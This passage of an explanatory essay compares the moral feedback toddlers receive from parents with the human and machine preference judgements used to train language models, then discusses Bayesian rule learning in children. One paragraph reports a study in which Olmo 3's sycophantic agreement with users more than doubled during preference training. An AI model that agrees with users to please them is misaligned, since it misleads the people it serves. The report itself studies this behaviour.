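Dahl logged only what mothers did, excluding praise, so a father telling the child off or a brother hitting back didn't count. The dissertation, which draws on the same home visits, found that children harmed others on purpose and without provocation 0.85 times an hour at 14 months, 1.42 at 19 months and 1.27 at 24 months. Mothers intervened over harm of any kind only 0.67 times an hour. The two counts use different definitions, but mothers apparently didn't intervene in many cases of harm. In those cases, the child may still have received feedback from the victim's crying.

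A count of events also misses the information in tone of voice. Dahl describes recordings in which mothers were most likely to sound stern when their infant hurt someone and fearful when the infant was in danger. They tended to sound loving or playful about mess and inconvenience. An infant who doesn't know the word "sister" could still notice the difference. Some guidance is purely physical, such as lifting a child away from an electrical cord. This made up 30 per cent of the guidance the Chicago families gave their children at age one, and 10 per cent at age three.

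Children can also learn from the absence of a reaction. In another study that Dahl summarises, mothers responded to 85 per cent of the times their infants hurt someone, 62 per cent of the times they did something unsafe and 46 per cent of the times they caused inconvenience. So a child can learn that hitting usually gets a reaction while banging a spoon often gets none. The observers' totals leave out this contrast because they count only reactions.

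The biggest omission is normative input that isn't about the child's own behaviour. If a girl's brother is corrected as often as the children in Dahl's study, she could witness another 160,000 corrections before she turns four, though she would miss some while asleep or in another room. Bedtime stories, other children at nursery and adults complaining about the neighbours would add more. Nobody has a comparable count of these, so the totals are best read as estimates of feedback and direct guidance alone.

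Some of these errors make the totals too high and others make them too low, and several could change a total by a factor of two. Only much larger errors could reduce hundreds of thousands of events to a few thousand.

### Parents correct conduct more than grammar

Suppose the girl comes into the kitchen and says, "Me hitted him." Her mother will almost certainly say something about the hitting but probably won't correct the verb.

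In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon studied whether parents' approval of what their children said depended on its grammar. They wrote that there was not "even a shred of evidence" that it did (quoted by the linguist Paul Seedhouse). Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman explain in *Brown & Hanlon revisited* (1984) that parents responded to the meaning instead. Seedhouse traces the "no negative evidence" hypothesis to Brown and Hanlon's study. This hypothesis holds that children learn their first language without being told which of their sentences are ungrammatical.

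A learner who hears only correct sentences has trouble recovering from a rule that is too broad. If a child decides that every past tense ends in "-ed", hearing "walked" and "jumped" will not prove her wrong. Hearing "hit" used as a past tense may make her suspicious, but nobody tells her that "hitted" is impossible. If she stops saying "hitted" anyway, something other than explicit correction must be responsible, and some linguists have concluded that part of it is inborn.

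Children get more evidence about their grammar mistakes than the hypothesis implies, but they have to notice it in the middle of a conversation about something else. Brown and Hanlon looked for open approval and disapproval in the parent's next reply. Later researchers found that adults often repeat a child's faulty sentence in a corrected form ("Oh, you hit him?"), that they rephrase faulty sentences more often than correct ones, and that children often pick up the correction.

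Mistakes in conduct get a far more direct response. When toddlers in Dahl's study hurt someone and the mother gave a command, 90 per cent of the time the command was direct, like "don't hit your brother", rather than a suggestion like "let's not hit each other". Mothers gave in or compromised in only 2.5 per cent of these situations, compared with about 10 per cent when the problem was inconvenience. A toddler who acts on the rule "I can bite people when I'm excited" will usually find out within seconds that it is wrong.

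Children get plenty of negative evidence about their behaviour, so an argument that moral input is poor can't simply borrow its premise from linguistics. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues in *Is Morality Innate* that parents all over the world punish children to make them behave, and that the bad feelings this causes become attached to the punished behaviour. He thinks this could help explain, without an inborn moral code, why every culture has rules backed by emotion.

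A narrower version of the argument holds even if children are corrected very often. Prinz attributes it to the philosopher Susan Dwyer, who points out that children begin to distinguish moral rules from conventions between the ages of two and three. Parents penalise breaches of both without explaining that there are two kinds of rule, so a child could hear "no" half a million times without learning which kind of rule each one enforced.

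Dahl's results partly answer this, because mothers responded differently to different kinds of offence without ever naming the differences. When they explained their responses, they talked about harm to others in 63 per cent of cases where the child had harmed someone and in at most 1 per cent of other cases. Their voices and willingness to compromise differed too. But Dahl compared only harming others, endangering oneself and making a mess. The analysis excluded breaches of convention, such as wearing the wrong clothes, which made up only 2 per cent of situations. So it remains possible that toddlers get few clues to the distinction Dwyer has in mind, even though they get many corrections.

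### Children who learn mostly by watching

All of these counts come from American homes, where adults talk to small children a great deal. The anthropologist David Lancy argues in *The Anthropology of Childhood* that this is unusual. In most societies that anthropologists have described, adults rarely set out to teach young children anything. Children watch people work, copy them in play and join in as soon as they can be useful. The psychologist Barbara Rogoff calls this "learning by observing and pitching in".

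Rogoff and Maricela Correa-Chávez tested one part of this idea in 2009. An adult showed a child how to build a toy while the child's sibling, aged five to 11, sat nearby with a different toy and no instruction to pay attention. Among these siblings, Guatemalan Mayan children whose mothers had little schooling watched for longer than European American children and learned more about how to build the toy. The lesson was about building a toy, so the study doesn't show that children absorb norms in the same way. But the experiment described earlier, in which three-year-olds protested after seeing a single demonstration of how to handle an object, suggests that watching can teach norms as well.

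Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Tsimane', who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, spent less than a minute of each daylight hour talking one-on-one to children under four. Tsimane' children still grow up to speak the language and live by the customs of their community. If they receive far fewer corrections than children in Kansas, then learning norms can't require hundreds of thousands of feedback events.

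But children who are spoken to very little may still be corrected often. One minute of talk could hold 20 reprimands of three seconds each, twice the number Dahl recorded per hour. People can also correct a toddler with a look, take a knife away, or leave the correcting to an older cousin. Finding out how much feedback these children get would require logging reactions to their behaviour, as Dahl did. Until then, the Bolivian figures are good evidence that children can manage with little conversation directed at them, but much weaker evidence that they can manage with little correction.

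Among the Kansas families, children in professional homes received about six times as much encouragement as children in homes on welfare, yet Hart and Risley write that all the children learned to be "socially appropriate members of the family". This was the observers' impression rather than a measurement, and it covers basic good behaviour more than moral judgement. If it is roughly right, children can learn how to behave at home without most of the 670,000 affirmatives that a child in a professional family hears by the age of four.

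## How much human feedback goes into a language model?

By age four, an American child has received several hundred thousand reactions and instructions about behaviour, of which perhaps 10,000 to 35,000 concern harm or fairness. Some developers have published similar counts for their models. The best unit is again the episode, so choosing between two answers counts as one, and so does ranking nine. A contractor's demonstration isn't a feedback event, because it sets an example rather than responding to something the model did.

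### From a backflip to a million comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do backflips. People can recognise a good backflip, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards one. One of the researchers watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip. A reward model learned to predict these choices while the robot practised whatever the model scored highly. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot had learned to flip, land upright and repeat.

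The timing of the feedback mattered as well as the amount. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the results were poor. In the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. Cost was already an issue. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

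For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked four to nine answers to each of another 33,000. Reinforcement learning used a further 31,000 prompts, with no human labels. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the contractors' rankings can be counted as 33,000 judgements or as roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

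In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and a separate set of about 44,000 for harmlessness. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Early in the project, roughly 20 people supplied about 80 per cent of the data, so this small group's ideas of harm had a great deal of influence.

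The 44,000 harmlessness comparisons are also an odd way to teach morals. Workers tried to provoke the model into behaving badly and then chose the more harmful of its two answers, and training treated the other answer as the better one. The conversation continued from the worse answer, so it tended to deteriorate, and workers could end up comparing two bad answers. The researchers acknowledged that this explored bad behaviour thoroughly but was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

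Meta collected much more feedback for *Llama 2* (2023), including 1,418,091 comparisons by annotators about helpfulness and safety. The annotators delivered new batches every week to keep the reward models up to date with the changing chat model. Meta had stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, partly because the model's own answers were often as good as those people wrote. The reward models were still improving with more comparisons.

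Even in Meta's safety data, a comparison often gives little information about the line between safe and unsafe. Both answers were safe in 47 per cent of the pairs, and both were unsafe in 35 per cent. Only 18 per cent contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one. Meta left out any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

Developers also use judgements that people made for other reasons. Meta's list of public datasets includes more than a million comparisons from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, points out that Anthropic first trained its reward models on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. People who vote on each other's answers aren't responding to the model, so their votes count as normative input rather than feedback.

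### How one comparison changes a reward model

Suppose a user asks how to get back at a noisy neighbour. Answer A suggests knocking on the door, and answer B suggests letting down the neighbour's tyres. The reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 1.2. The formula given earlier puts the probability that a person will choose A at 1 / (1 + e), or 27 per cent. The annotator chooses A.

The training algorithm then calculates a loss, which measures how badly the prediction went:

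loss = −ln P(A preferred to B)

Here the loss is 1.31. If the reward model had given A a 99 per cent chance, it would have been 0.01. The algorithm reduces the loss by changing every parameter slightly:

change = step size × (1 − P) × (slope of A's score − slope of B's score)

The slope of a score measures how the score would respond to a small change in each parameter, so the algorithm can use it to raise A's score and lower B's. The update is scaled by 1 − P, so the model learns most from verdicts to which it gave a low probability. Here the factor is 0.73. If A had already been two points ahead, P would have been 88 per cent and the factor only 0.12, about a sixth as large.

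The same parameters score every answer, so feedback on an answer about tyres also changes the scores of answers about scratching cars or playing loud music in revenge. How widely the feedback generalizes depends on the reward model's inductive bias, much of which comes from pretraining. Meta, for instance, built its reward models from versions of its chat model so that they started with the same knowledge.

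Christiano and colleagues adjusted this procedure by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which stops the reward model from predicting any choice with more than 95 per cent confidence. Meta also asked annotators how much better the preferred answer was, and required a bigger gap between the two answers' scores when the difference was large. Its safety reward model matched annotators' choices on 94 per cent of the safety pairs in which they rated one answer "significantly better", but on only 55 per cent of those in which they rated the difference negligible or were unsure.

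### How 16 principles become 182,831 judgements

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human judgements about harm with a model's judgements. They wrote 16 short principles and collected 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. A model that people had trained only to be helpful answered each prompt, often badly. The researchers then instructed it to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and to rewrite the answer. Four rounds per prompt produced about 731,000 revised answers, which a pretrained model learned to imitate.

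Next, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt for comparison. The researchers gave both to a separate feedback model, along with the conversation and another randomly chosen principle. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The feedback model had to reply with A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter. If it gave A 70 per cent, they trained the reward model to predict 70 per cent rather than 100.

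With one comparison per prompt, each principle produced an average of 11,400 judgements. The researchers mixed these with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the whole set, then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

The 182,831 judgements contain hardly any human guidance beyond the principles. Once the researchers had chosen the feedback model, prompts, principles and a few worked examples, the labels could vary only by chance. The feedback model's understanding of what a wise or polite person would say came mostly from pretraining. Bai and colleagues remark that the principles involve "such a small number of bits of information" that those bits deserve careful study. Kundu, Bai and colleagues later tried a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023).

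The *Constitutional AI* experiment still needed a lot of human work. People wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts, and their judgements had trained the helpful model that criticised the answers. Crowdworkers also made 18,409 comparisons, including 8,135 about harm, to test 24 versions of the models. The researchers could therefore train the model without human verdicts on harm, but they still used thousands of them to check whether the training had worked.

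*Apertus* (2025), an open Swiss model, took a similar approach to controversial issues. Its charter has 11 articles, and survey respondents rated how far chatbots should follow each one. Another model, Qwen3-32B, then scored answers by how well they followed the charter. To check the scores, the developers had Qwen3-32B make good answers progressively worse and looked at whether the scores fell. This test shows that Qwen3-32B can recognise deliberately spoiled answers, but not that it interprets the charter as the respondents would.

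### Human and machine judgements in open recipes

A recent language model may receive little direct human feedback. The Instruct version of Olmo 3, for example, learned from demonstrations for about 2.15 million prompts and from 259,922 preference pairs, of which 26,671 used safety prompts. No person compared the two answers in any of these pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks the pairs down by origin. A GPT model judged about 125,000 of them. For another 125,000, the developers took one answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and one from a model with 0.6 billion, and labelled the larger model's answer as better. The remaining 10,000 were longer conversations, which also contrasted stronger and weaker models.

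Ettinger and colleagues used this stage mainly to make the model more capable. On their safety tests, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 92.1 after training on demonstrations, 88.9 after the preference pairs and 89.5 at the end of training. Any safety gains from post-training apparently came before the preference pairs.

Preference pairs that no human judged can still affect a model's values. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* found that the smaller Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with users to please them) more than doubled during the preference stage. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to less sycophancy than training on the pairs labelled by model size. A developer could easily introduce such a tendency without anyone approving it.

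NVIDIA's Nemotron models use more human judgement. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) learned from 82,000 pairs, including 10,000 from a human-annotated dataset called HelpSteer2 and 40,000 from its successor, HelpSteer3. The developers made some of the other pairs by having a strong model write a bad answer, for example by giving it a slightly different question.

Each human-labelled pair represents several people's opinions. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five annotators judged each pair, and more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. If the earlier 10,000 pairs had as many annotators each, *Nemotron-Cascade* drew on 150,000 to 250,000 individual judgements. But the developers kept only the three judgements that agreed best, and dropped the pair if those differed too much. This removes careless answers, but it can also remove cases where people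 really disagree about what is good.

The human judgements in these recipes are mostly about ordinary helpfulness. HelpSteer3 covers general questions, science, programming and multilingual tasks. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA added public votes from a dataset of about 140,000 and used model-generated data for safety. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused this mixture. In its reinforcement learning, a model compared every pair of answers to the same prompt, so 16 answers would require 120 machine judgements and no new human ones.

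### What leading laboratories disclose

The detailed counts from leading laboratories date from 2022, for InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistant, and 2023, for Llama 2. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published comparable figures for their current models, so outsiders don't know how many people judge those models' answers, what share of the judgements concern harm, or how much the developers rely on ratings from ordinary users. Anthropic does publish its constitution, which sets out the standards its training aims at.

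Bai and colleagues argued in *Constitutional AI* that even publishing the human feedback labels reveals little about the aims of training, because nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of them. A list of principles is much easier to inspect, but readers would still need to examine the machine judgements to learn how the feedback model applied the principles.

### How much information is in a judgement?

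Such different events are easier to compare in bits. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons contain at most 162,000 bits. A full ranking of K answers conveys at most log₂(K!) bits, which is 4.6 for four answers and 18.5 for nine. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings therefore contain at most 150,000 bits if each covered four answers, or 610,000 if each covered nine.

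Counting pairs would exaggerate the amount of human feedback. Nine answers form 36 pairs, but if A beats B and B beats C, we already know that A beats C. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned quirks of the training data that didn't carry over to new cases. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each ranking together.

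Llama 2's comparisons contain at most 1.4 million bits, or one bit each, if we count only which response the annotator chose. Annotators also picked one of four strengths of preference, so each comparison had eight possible answers and could contain up to three bits, for a total of 4.3 million.

All of these figures are upper limits, because people are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their own comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer only 68 per cent of the time. Suppose each person has a stable preference and reports it correctly with probability q, independently each time. The two reports agree when both are right or both are wrong:

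q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68

This gives q = 0.8. If both answers are equally likely to be the preferred one, a report that is right 80 per cent of the time conveys

1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits

At that rate, Llama 2's choices would contain about 400,000 bits rather than 1.4 million. The 68 per cent comes from only 75 comparisons about how a chatbot should use its memory of the user, so 0.28 bits per comparison is a rough illustration. But other agreement rates are similar. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63 per cent of the time. Some of that disagreement may reflect different values rather than mistakes, in which case the judgements do carry information, but about each person's own standards rather than a shared one.

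A predictable judgement also carries little information, however reliable it is. *RightDiff* (2026) takes this into account in training a model to judge answers. From a pool of about 109,000 pairs, it reserved 5,000 for reinforcement learning, choosing pairs that the model had judged correctly in only two to six of eight attempts. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes almost the opposite filter, in which a large model judged each pair again and any pair where it contradicted the original label was discarded. This removes mistakes, but it also removes any judgement in which a person noticed something the large model missed.

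A written explanation can convey much more information than a choice. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators chose between two answers, marked whether each one leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, and described the problem in their own words. The choice and the four yes-or-no labels convey at most five bits. The description has no such limit, and one that picks out a single reason from a thousand equally plausible ones conveys about ten bits. A reason such as "the landlord doesn't need to know about her illness" also applies to employers and neighbours.

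Explanations can be short. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) uses human explanations of one or two sentences, averaging about 270 characters. But many of the bits in a sentence only reflect the writer's phrasing, and an ordinary reward model doesn't use the explanation, so developers have to design the training to use it. One of the two methods in *PrivacyAlign* does this by giving the annotators' comments to the model that judges new answers.

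### Children and models compared

The table below compares these models with an American four-year-old. The child's word count is Frank's average rate multiplied by four years.

| Learner | Language received | Feedback events from people | Events about harm or fairness | People giving feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child by age four | About 27 million words | 160,000 to 770,000 | 10,000 to 35,000 | Parents, siblings and a few others |
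| InstructGPT | About 300 billion tokens | 33,000 rankings | Not counted separately | About 40 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant | Hundreds of billions of tokens | 162,000 comparisons | 44,000 | About 20 gave most of the early data |
| *Constitutional AI* | Hundreds of billions of tokens | 135,296 comparisons | None in training (182,831 by a model) | Crowdworkers |
| *Llama 2* | 2 trillion tokens | 1,418,091 comparisons | Part of the total | Annotators hired through vendors |
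| *Nemotron-Cascade* | Trillions of tokens | 150,000 to 250,000 judgements of 50,000 pairs | Not counted separately | More than 6,400 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens | None in the preference data (259,922 machine-made pairs) | None (26,671 machine-made pairs) | None |

Language models don't generally receive more human feedback than a child does. InstructGPT received fewer feedback events than the lowest estimate for a child, and Anthropic's assistant received about as many as that estimate. Llama 2 is the clear exception. It received two to nine times as much feedback as a child, though it also trained on about 74,000 times as many tokens as the child has heard words. Only one model has a separate count of human judgements about harm, and that count is slightly above the highest estimate for a child.

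Measuring feedback in bits doesn't change this comparison much. If each of the child's feedback events also carries at most one bit, the limit for a child is 160,000 to 770,000 bits, which overlaps with the limits for InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant. Children also get explanations, roughly 4,300 of them about harm by Dahl's figures, and a parent's explanation can carry more than one bit, as an annotator's can.

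The comparison leaves out the text each judgement refers to. Llama 2's examples average about 800 tokens, so its feedback data alone contains more than a billion tokens, counting repeated parts of conversations. That is about 40 times the number of words a four-year-old has heard. A text-only model needs the situation spelled out, whereas a child's "no" refers to something the child has just done and can still see.

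The zero for Olmo 3 also leaves out any human feedback it inherited from other models. It probably inherited some, because its preference data relied on GPT models from OpenAI, which had been training models on contractors' judgements since InstructGPT. That feedback would have reached Olmo 3 through its judge model's verdicts and through demonstrations that other models wrote. Nobody outside the companies that built those models can say how many human judgements this represents, so Olmo 3 doesn't show that a model can learn values without human feedback.

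## How can a learner infer a general rule from a few examples?

How much a model or a child learns from a judgement or correction depends on which rules the learner considers and how it weighs the evidence for each. One correction can rule out a single act or settle thousands of cases, so counting judgements and corrections doesn't measure how much was learned. Psychologists and philosophers have used Bayes' rule, from probability theory, to work out what a sensible learner would conclude.

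### The size principle

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of candidate rules and gives each one a prior probability, which is how likely it seems before any evidence. It then multiplies each prior by the likelihood, the probability of getting these examples if that rule were true. Finally, it rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the new probability of each rule.

Suppose a girl starts at a new nursery and wants to know what it forbids. A narrow rule would cover four kinds of act that hurt people: hitting, biting, kicking and pushing. A broad rule would cover those four plus eight kinds of rowdiness, such as shouting and running indoors, which makes 12. Her teacher gives three examples of forbidden acts, and all three hurt people, so they fit both rules. If the teacher picks each example at random from the acts the rule forbids, the likelihood of n examples is:

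likelihood = (1 / size of the rule)^n

The probability of seeing these three examples is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, under the narrow rule and (1/12)³, or 1 in 1,728, under the broad one. The examples are therefore 27 times as likely under the narrow rule. If the girl first thought the two rules equally likely, she should now be 96 per cent sure of the narrow one, and each further example of the same sort triples the odds in its favour.

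This is the size principle. When several rules fit the examples, the narrowest gets the most support, and its lead grows exponentially with the number of examples. The philosopher Joshua May illustrates it with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023). A friend secretly picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it 12 times, getting a number below six every time. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to produce them as the ten-sided one. In the same way, nobody has to tell the girl that shouting is allowed, because if the rule covered shouting, it would be odd for the teacher never to mention it.

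The argument depends on where the examples come from. Suppose the teacher only reacts to what the girl does. Both rules predict a "no" whenever she hits someone, so three scoldings for hitting favour neither rule. To tell them apart, she has to notice that the teacher says nothing when she shouts. Most of the corrections Dahl counted were such reactions, so it matters that mothers responded to harm far more reliably than to inconvenience. Annotators who judge a language model's answers are also reacting to what the learner did, whereas contractors who write demonstrations choose the examples themselves.

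### Doing harm and letting it happen

The girl who knocked down her brother's tower could have learned a narrow rule against knocking towers down or a broad one that also required her to stop the dog. Every way of breaking the narrow rule also breaks the broad one. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that the size principle can explain why people usually infer narrow rules. Parents mostly tell children what to do and what not to do, and rarely scold them for failing to prevent something. If rules often covered such failures, it would be a strange coincidence that the examples so rarely include them.

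*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, describes an experiment in which the researchers showed people examples of someone breaking an unfamiliar rule and then asked about new cases. People who had only seen examples of someone causing an outcome applied the rule to other acts with other outcomes, but not to failures to prevent an outcome. People applied the rule to such failures only if the examples had included some.

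Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, found that people inferred a rule about acts from a single example of a deliberate violation. The size principle alone can't easily explain this. If the broad rule covers three times as many cases as the narrow one, one example moves the odds only from even to 3 to 1 in favor of the narrow rule. The participants probably expected rules to be about acts before they saw any evidence.

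Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn this expectation from the other rules they know. They call it an overhypothesis, meaning a belief about what rules are generally like. In one experiment, some participants first learned three rules against causing an outcome, while others learned three rules against allowing one. The second group was more likely to think that the next rule also forbade allowing the outcome. Learning three such rules had a larger effect than learning one. In another experiment, people who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents too. A few minutes of experience can evidently shift the expectation, but this doesn't prove that experience created it.

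An overhypothesis greatly reduces the evidence a learner needs, because it applies to every rule the learner meets afterwards. A default for cases that no rule mentions also reduces it. In *Rational rules* (2021), Nichols argues that people can learn the general principle that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed. A child who has learned it doesn't need separate permission to hop or hum.

*Learning social rules* objects that this is a good way to learn arbitrary rules but a poor way to learn moral ones. Moral rules have purposes, and someone who asks what a rule is for may find that it should cover more cases, or fewer. If the girl understands that the tower rule protects her brother's feelings, she has a reason to stop the dog, even though nobody has scolded her for letting a tower fall. A learner who relied only on the size principle would stick to the narrow rule, and could never notice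 that a rule has a loophole or excludes people for no good reason.

May points out that many ordinary wrongs are failures to act, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can allow for these, since examples of such failures would teach people a broader rule that covers them. But then children would need such examples for each rule, or some other way to learn that it covers failures to act. May also proposes a test: if AI systems don't learn moral rules under the same conditions as children, that might count against Nichols's account.

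### Whom does the rule apply to?

The size principle makes a more precise prediction about which people a rule covers. If everyone caught breaking a rule belongs to a small minority, the rule probably applies only to that minority. If they all belong to a large majority, that is more likely to have happened by chance, and the rule could easily apply to everyone.

In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested this on 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight. Participants saw an island with about 100 inhabitants, divided into "Hibbles" and "Glerks". About a third of each group wore, say, a ribbon. A video then showed four ribbon-wearers from one group, each labelled "against the rule". The researchers varied the size of that group and asked whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule.

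They compared the answers with those of a Bayesian learner that began with no preference between a rule for one group and a rule for everyone. The four examples favoured the narrow rule by (1/0.2)⁴, or 625 to 1, when the group made up 20 per cent of the island, but by only 2.4 to 1 when it made up 80 per cent.

| Size of the group that broke the rule | Unbiased Bayesian learner applies the rule to the other group | Adults | Children aged 5 to 8 |
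|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the island | Under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | Not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults and seven- and eight-year-olds responded to group size in the direction the principle predicts. The children restricted the rule to one group in 33 per cent of usable trials when that group was small and 18 per cent when it was large. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone whatever the group's size, although those who gave a clear answer when putting the rule into words were sensitive to group size. The test therefore gives mixed support for the principle among five- and six-year-olds and provides no evidence about toddlers, who receive many of the corrections that observers have counted. An earlier meta-analysis, *Is children's norm learning rational?* (2021), covered 1,369 children aged four to 13 and found their inferences consistent with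 rational learning, or even biased towards applying rules to everyone.

Both adults and children applied the rule far more widely than the unbiased learner. Partington and colleagues explain that to learn anything useful from a few examples, a learner needs an inductive bias, which here means an initial preference for some broader rules. The size principle always favours the narrowest rule that fits the examples, which in this case is that these four individuals may not wear ribbons. A learner that gave every conceivable rule the same prior would choose that one and never generalise.

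A fixed preference for broad rules doesn't fully explain the figures, however. Adults would have had to start at about 240 to 1 in favour of the rule for everyone to end up at 28 per cent after evidence of 625 to 1, but at only about 2 to 1 to end up at 48 per cent in the large group. If they treated the four examples as a single piece of evidence, the starting odds would be much closer, at 1.9 to 1 and 1.2 to 1. People may therefore lean the way the size principle predicts but not multiply the evidence from each example as the formula does. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017), which covers areas other than norms, also calls the case that the principle is a general law of thought far from conclusive.

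### How much each person matters

Many moral questions require weighing one person's interests against another's, so a list of forbidden acts won't settle them. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) presents a model of how a child could learn to weigh these interests by watching other people choose.

Suppose the girl's aunt has a treat that would be worth 10 units of happiness to her nephew or 15 to a child she doesn't know, and gives it to her nephew. That suggests the nephew's happiness counts at least one and a half times as much to her as the other child's. In the model, how much someone cares about another person is a sum:

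weight on a person = attachment + (w_kin if they are related) + (w_group if they belong to the same group) + w_all + …

The w's are the strengths of six general principles, which cover oneself, relatives, one's own group, everyone, people with whom one exchanges favours, and members of a wider cooperative community. Attachment is any extra feeling for that particular person. If the aunt's w_kin is 0.4 and her w_all is 0.2, and we leave out the other terms, her nephew's treat is worth (0.4 + 0.2) × 10 = 6 to her and the other child's is worth 0.2 × 15 = 3. In the model, people usually choose the option they value more but sometimes slip, and they slip less often when the difference in value is large. For two options, this gives the same S-shaped formula that reward models use.

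The learner infers from people's choices how strongly each person holds each principle. This is much easier than learning separately how much each person cares about each of the others, which in a society of 20 people would mean estimating 380 numbers. With six principles per person, the learner estimates only 120. If the aunt has another nephew, the learner can also already guess how she will treat him.

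The model is also hierarchical, so it learns about individuals and groups at the same time. It assumes that members of a group have similar values that vary around an average, which the learner must also infer. Each member's choices therefore give some information about the others, including people the learner has never seen make a decision.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a learner in a society of 20 people from two groups and checked what it had inferred after observing 500, 1,000 and 2,000 choices. Most of the choices were made by the learner's relatives and members of its own group. The learner quickly worked out what those people valued but remained quite unsure about the other group's values.

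Five hundred is far fewer than the number of corrections a child receives. But the simulated learner knew exactly what everyone stood to gain or lose, and the researchers had given it the six principles. A girl watching her aunt doesn't know how much the other child wanted the treat, and may have to discover for herself that being related matters. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with too little built-in structure would learn slowly and generalise badly, while one with too much might be unable to represent the variety of people's real values. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) later applied a similar model to real people's moral judgements, with self-driving cars in mind. They report that limited data was enough to usefully describe what an individual or a group values.

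So far the learner only knows what other people value. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest two ways it might come to hold values of its own. It could move its weights towards those of people it cares about, beginning with a caregiver. It could also adjust its principles to fit its feelings about particular people. For example, a father who looks down on gay people might learn that his own child is gay and change his principles because he can't give up loving the child. May thinks this sort of reasoning explains Americans' rapid change of attitude towards gay people better than statistical rule learning does. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulations, a society that cared mainly about relatives and its own group hardly changed if people only copied each other. When a quarter of the people in each generation also became attached to someone chosen at random and adjusted their principles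 to fit, impartial principles dominated within three generations. The simulations don't test whether children learn this way.

### How many examples are enough?

Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much data learning requires, has a standard result for a learner with a finite list of candidate rules. The learner sees random cases with the right answers and picks any rule that gets them all right. The following number of examples, m, is enough:

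m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here |H| is the number of candidate rules, ε is the highest error rate we accept on new cases, and δ is the risk we accept of learning a rule with a higher error rate.

The proof starts with a rule that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. Such a rule gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and gets m examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). At most |H| rules are this bad, so the chance that any of them gets all m examples right is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ gives the formula.

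With ε and δ both at 5 per cent, a learner needs about 340 examples to choose among a million candidates, and about 14,000 to choose among 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. The requirement grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so doubling the list adds only 14 examples. Improving accuracy raises the requirement much faster. To be wrong at most once in a thousand cases, a learner with a million candidates needs about 17,000 examples.

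Twenty well-chosen questions would be enough for a million candidates, but a learner often gets no new information from random cases. The bound also has to hold for a learner that has no idea which candidates are more likely, and one with good priors may need far fewer examples. Even so, a child gets 10,000 to 35,000 corrections about harm and fairness, which is roughly the number the bound requires for 2^1000 candidates.

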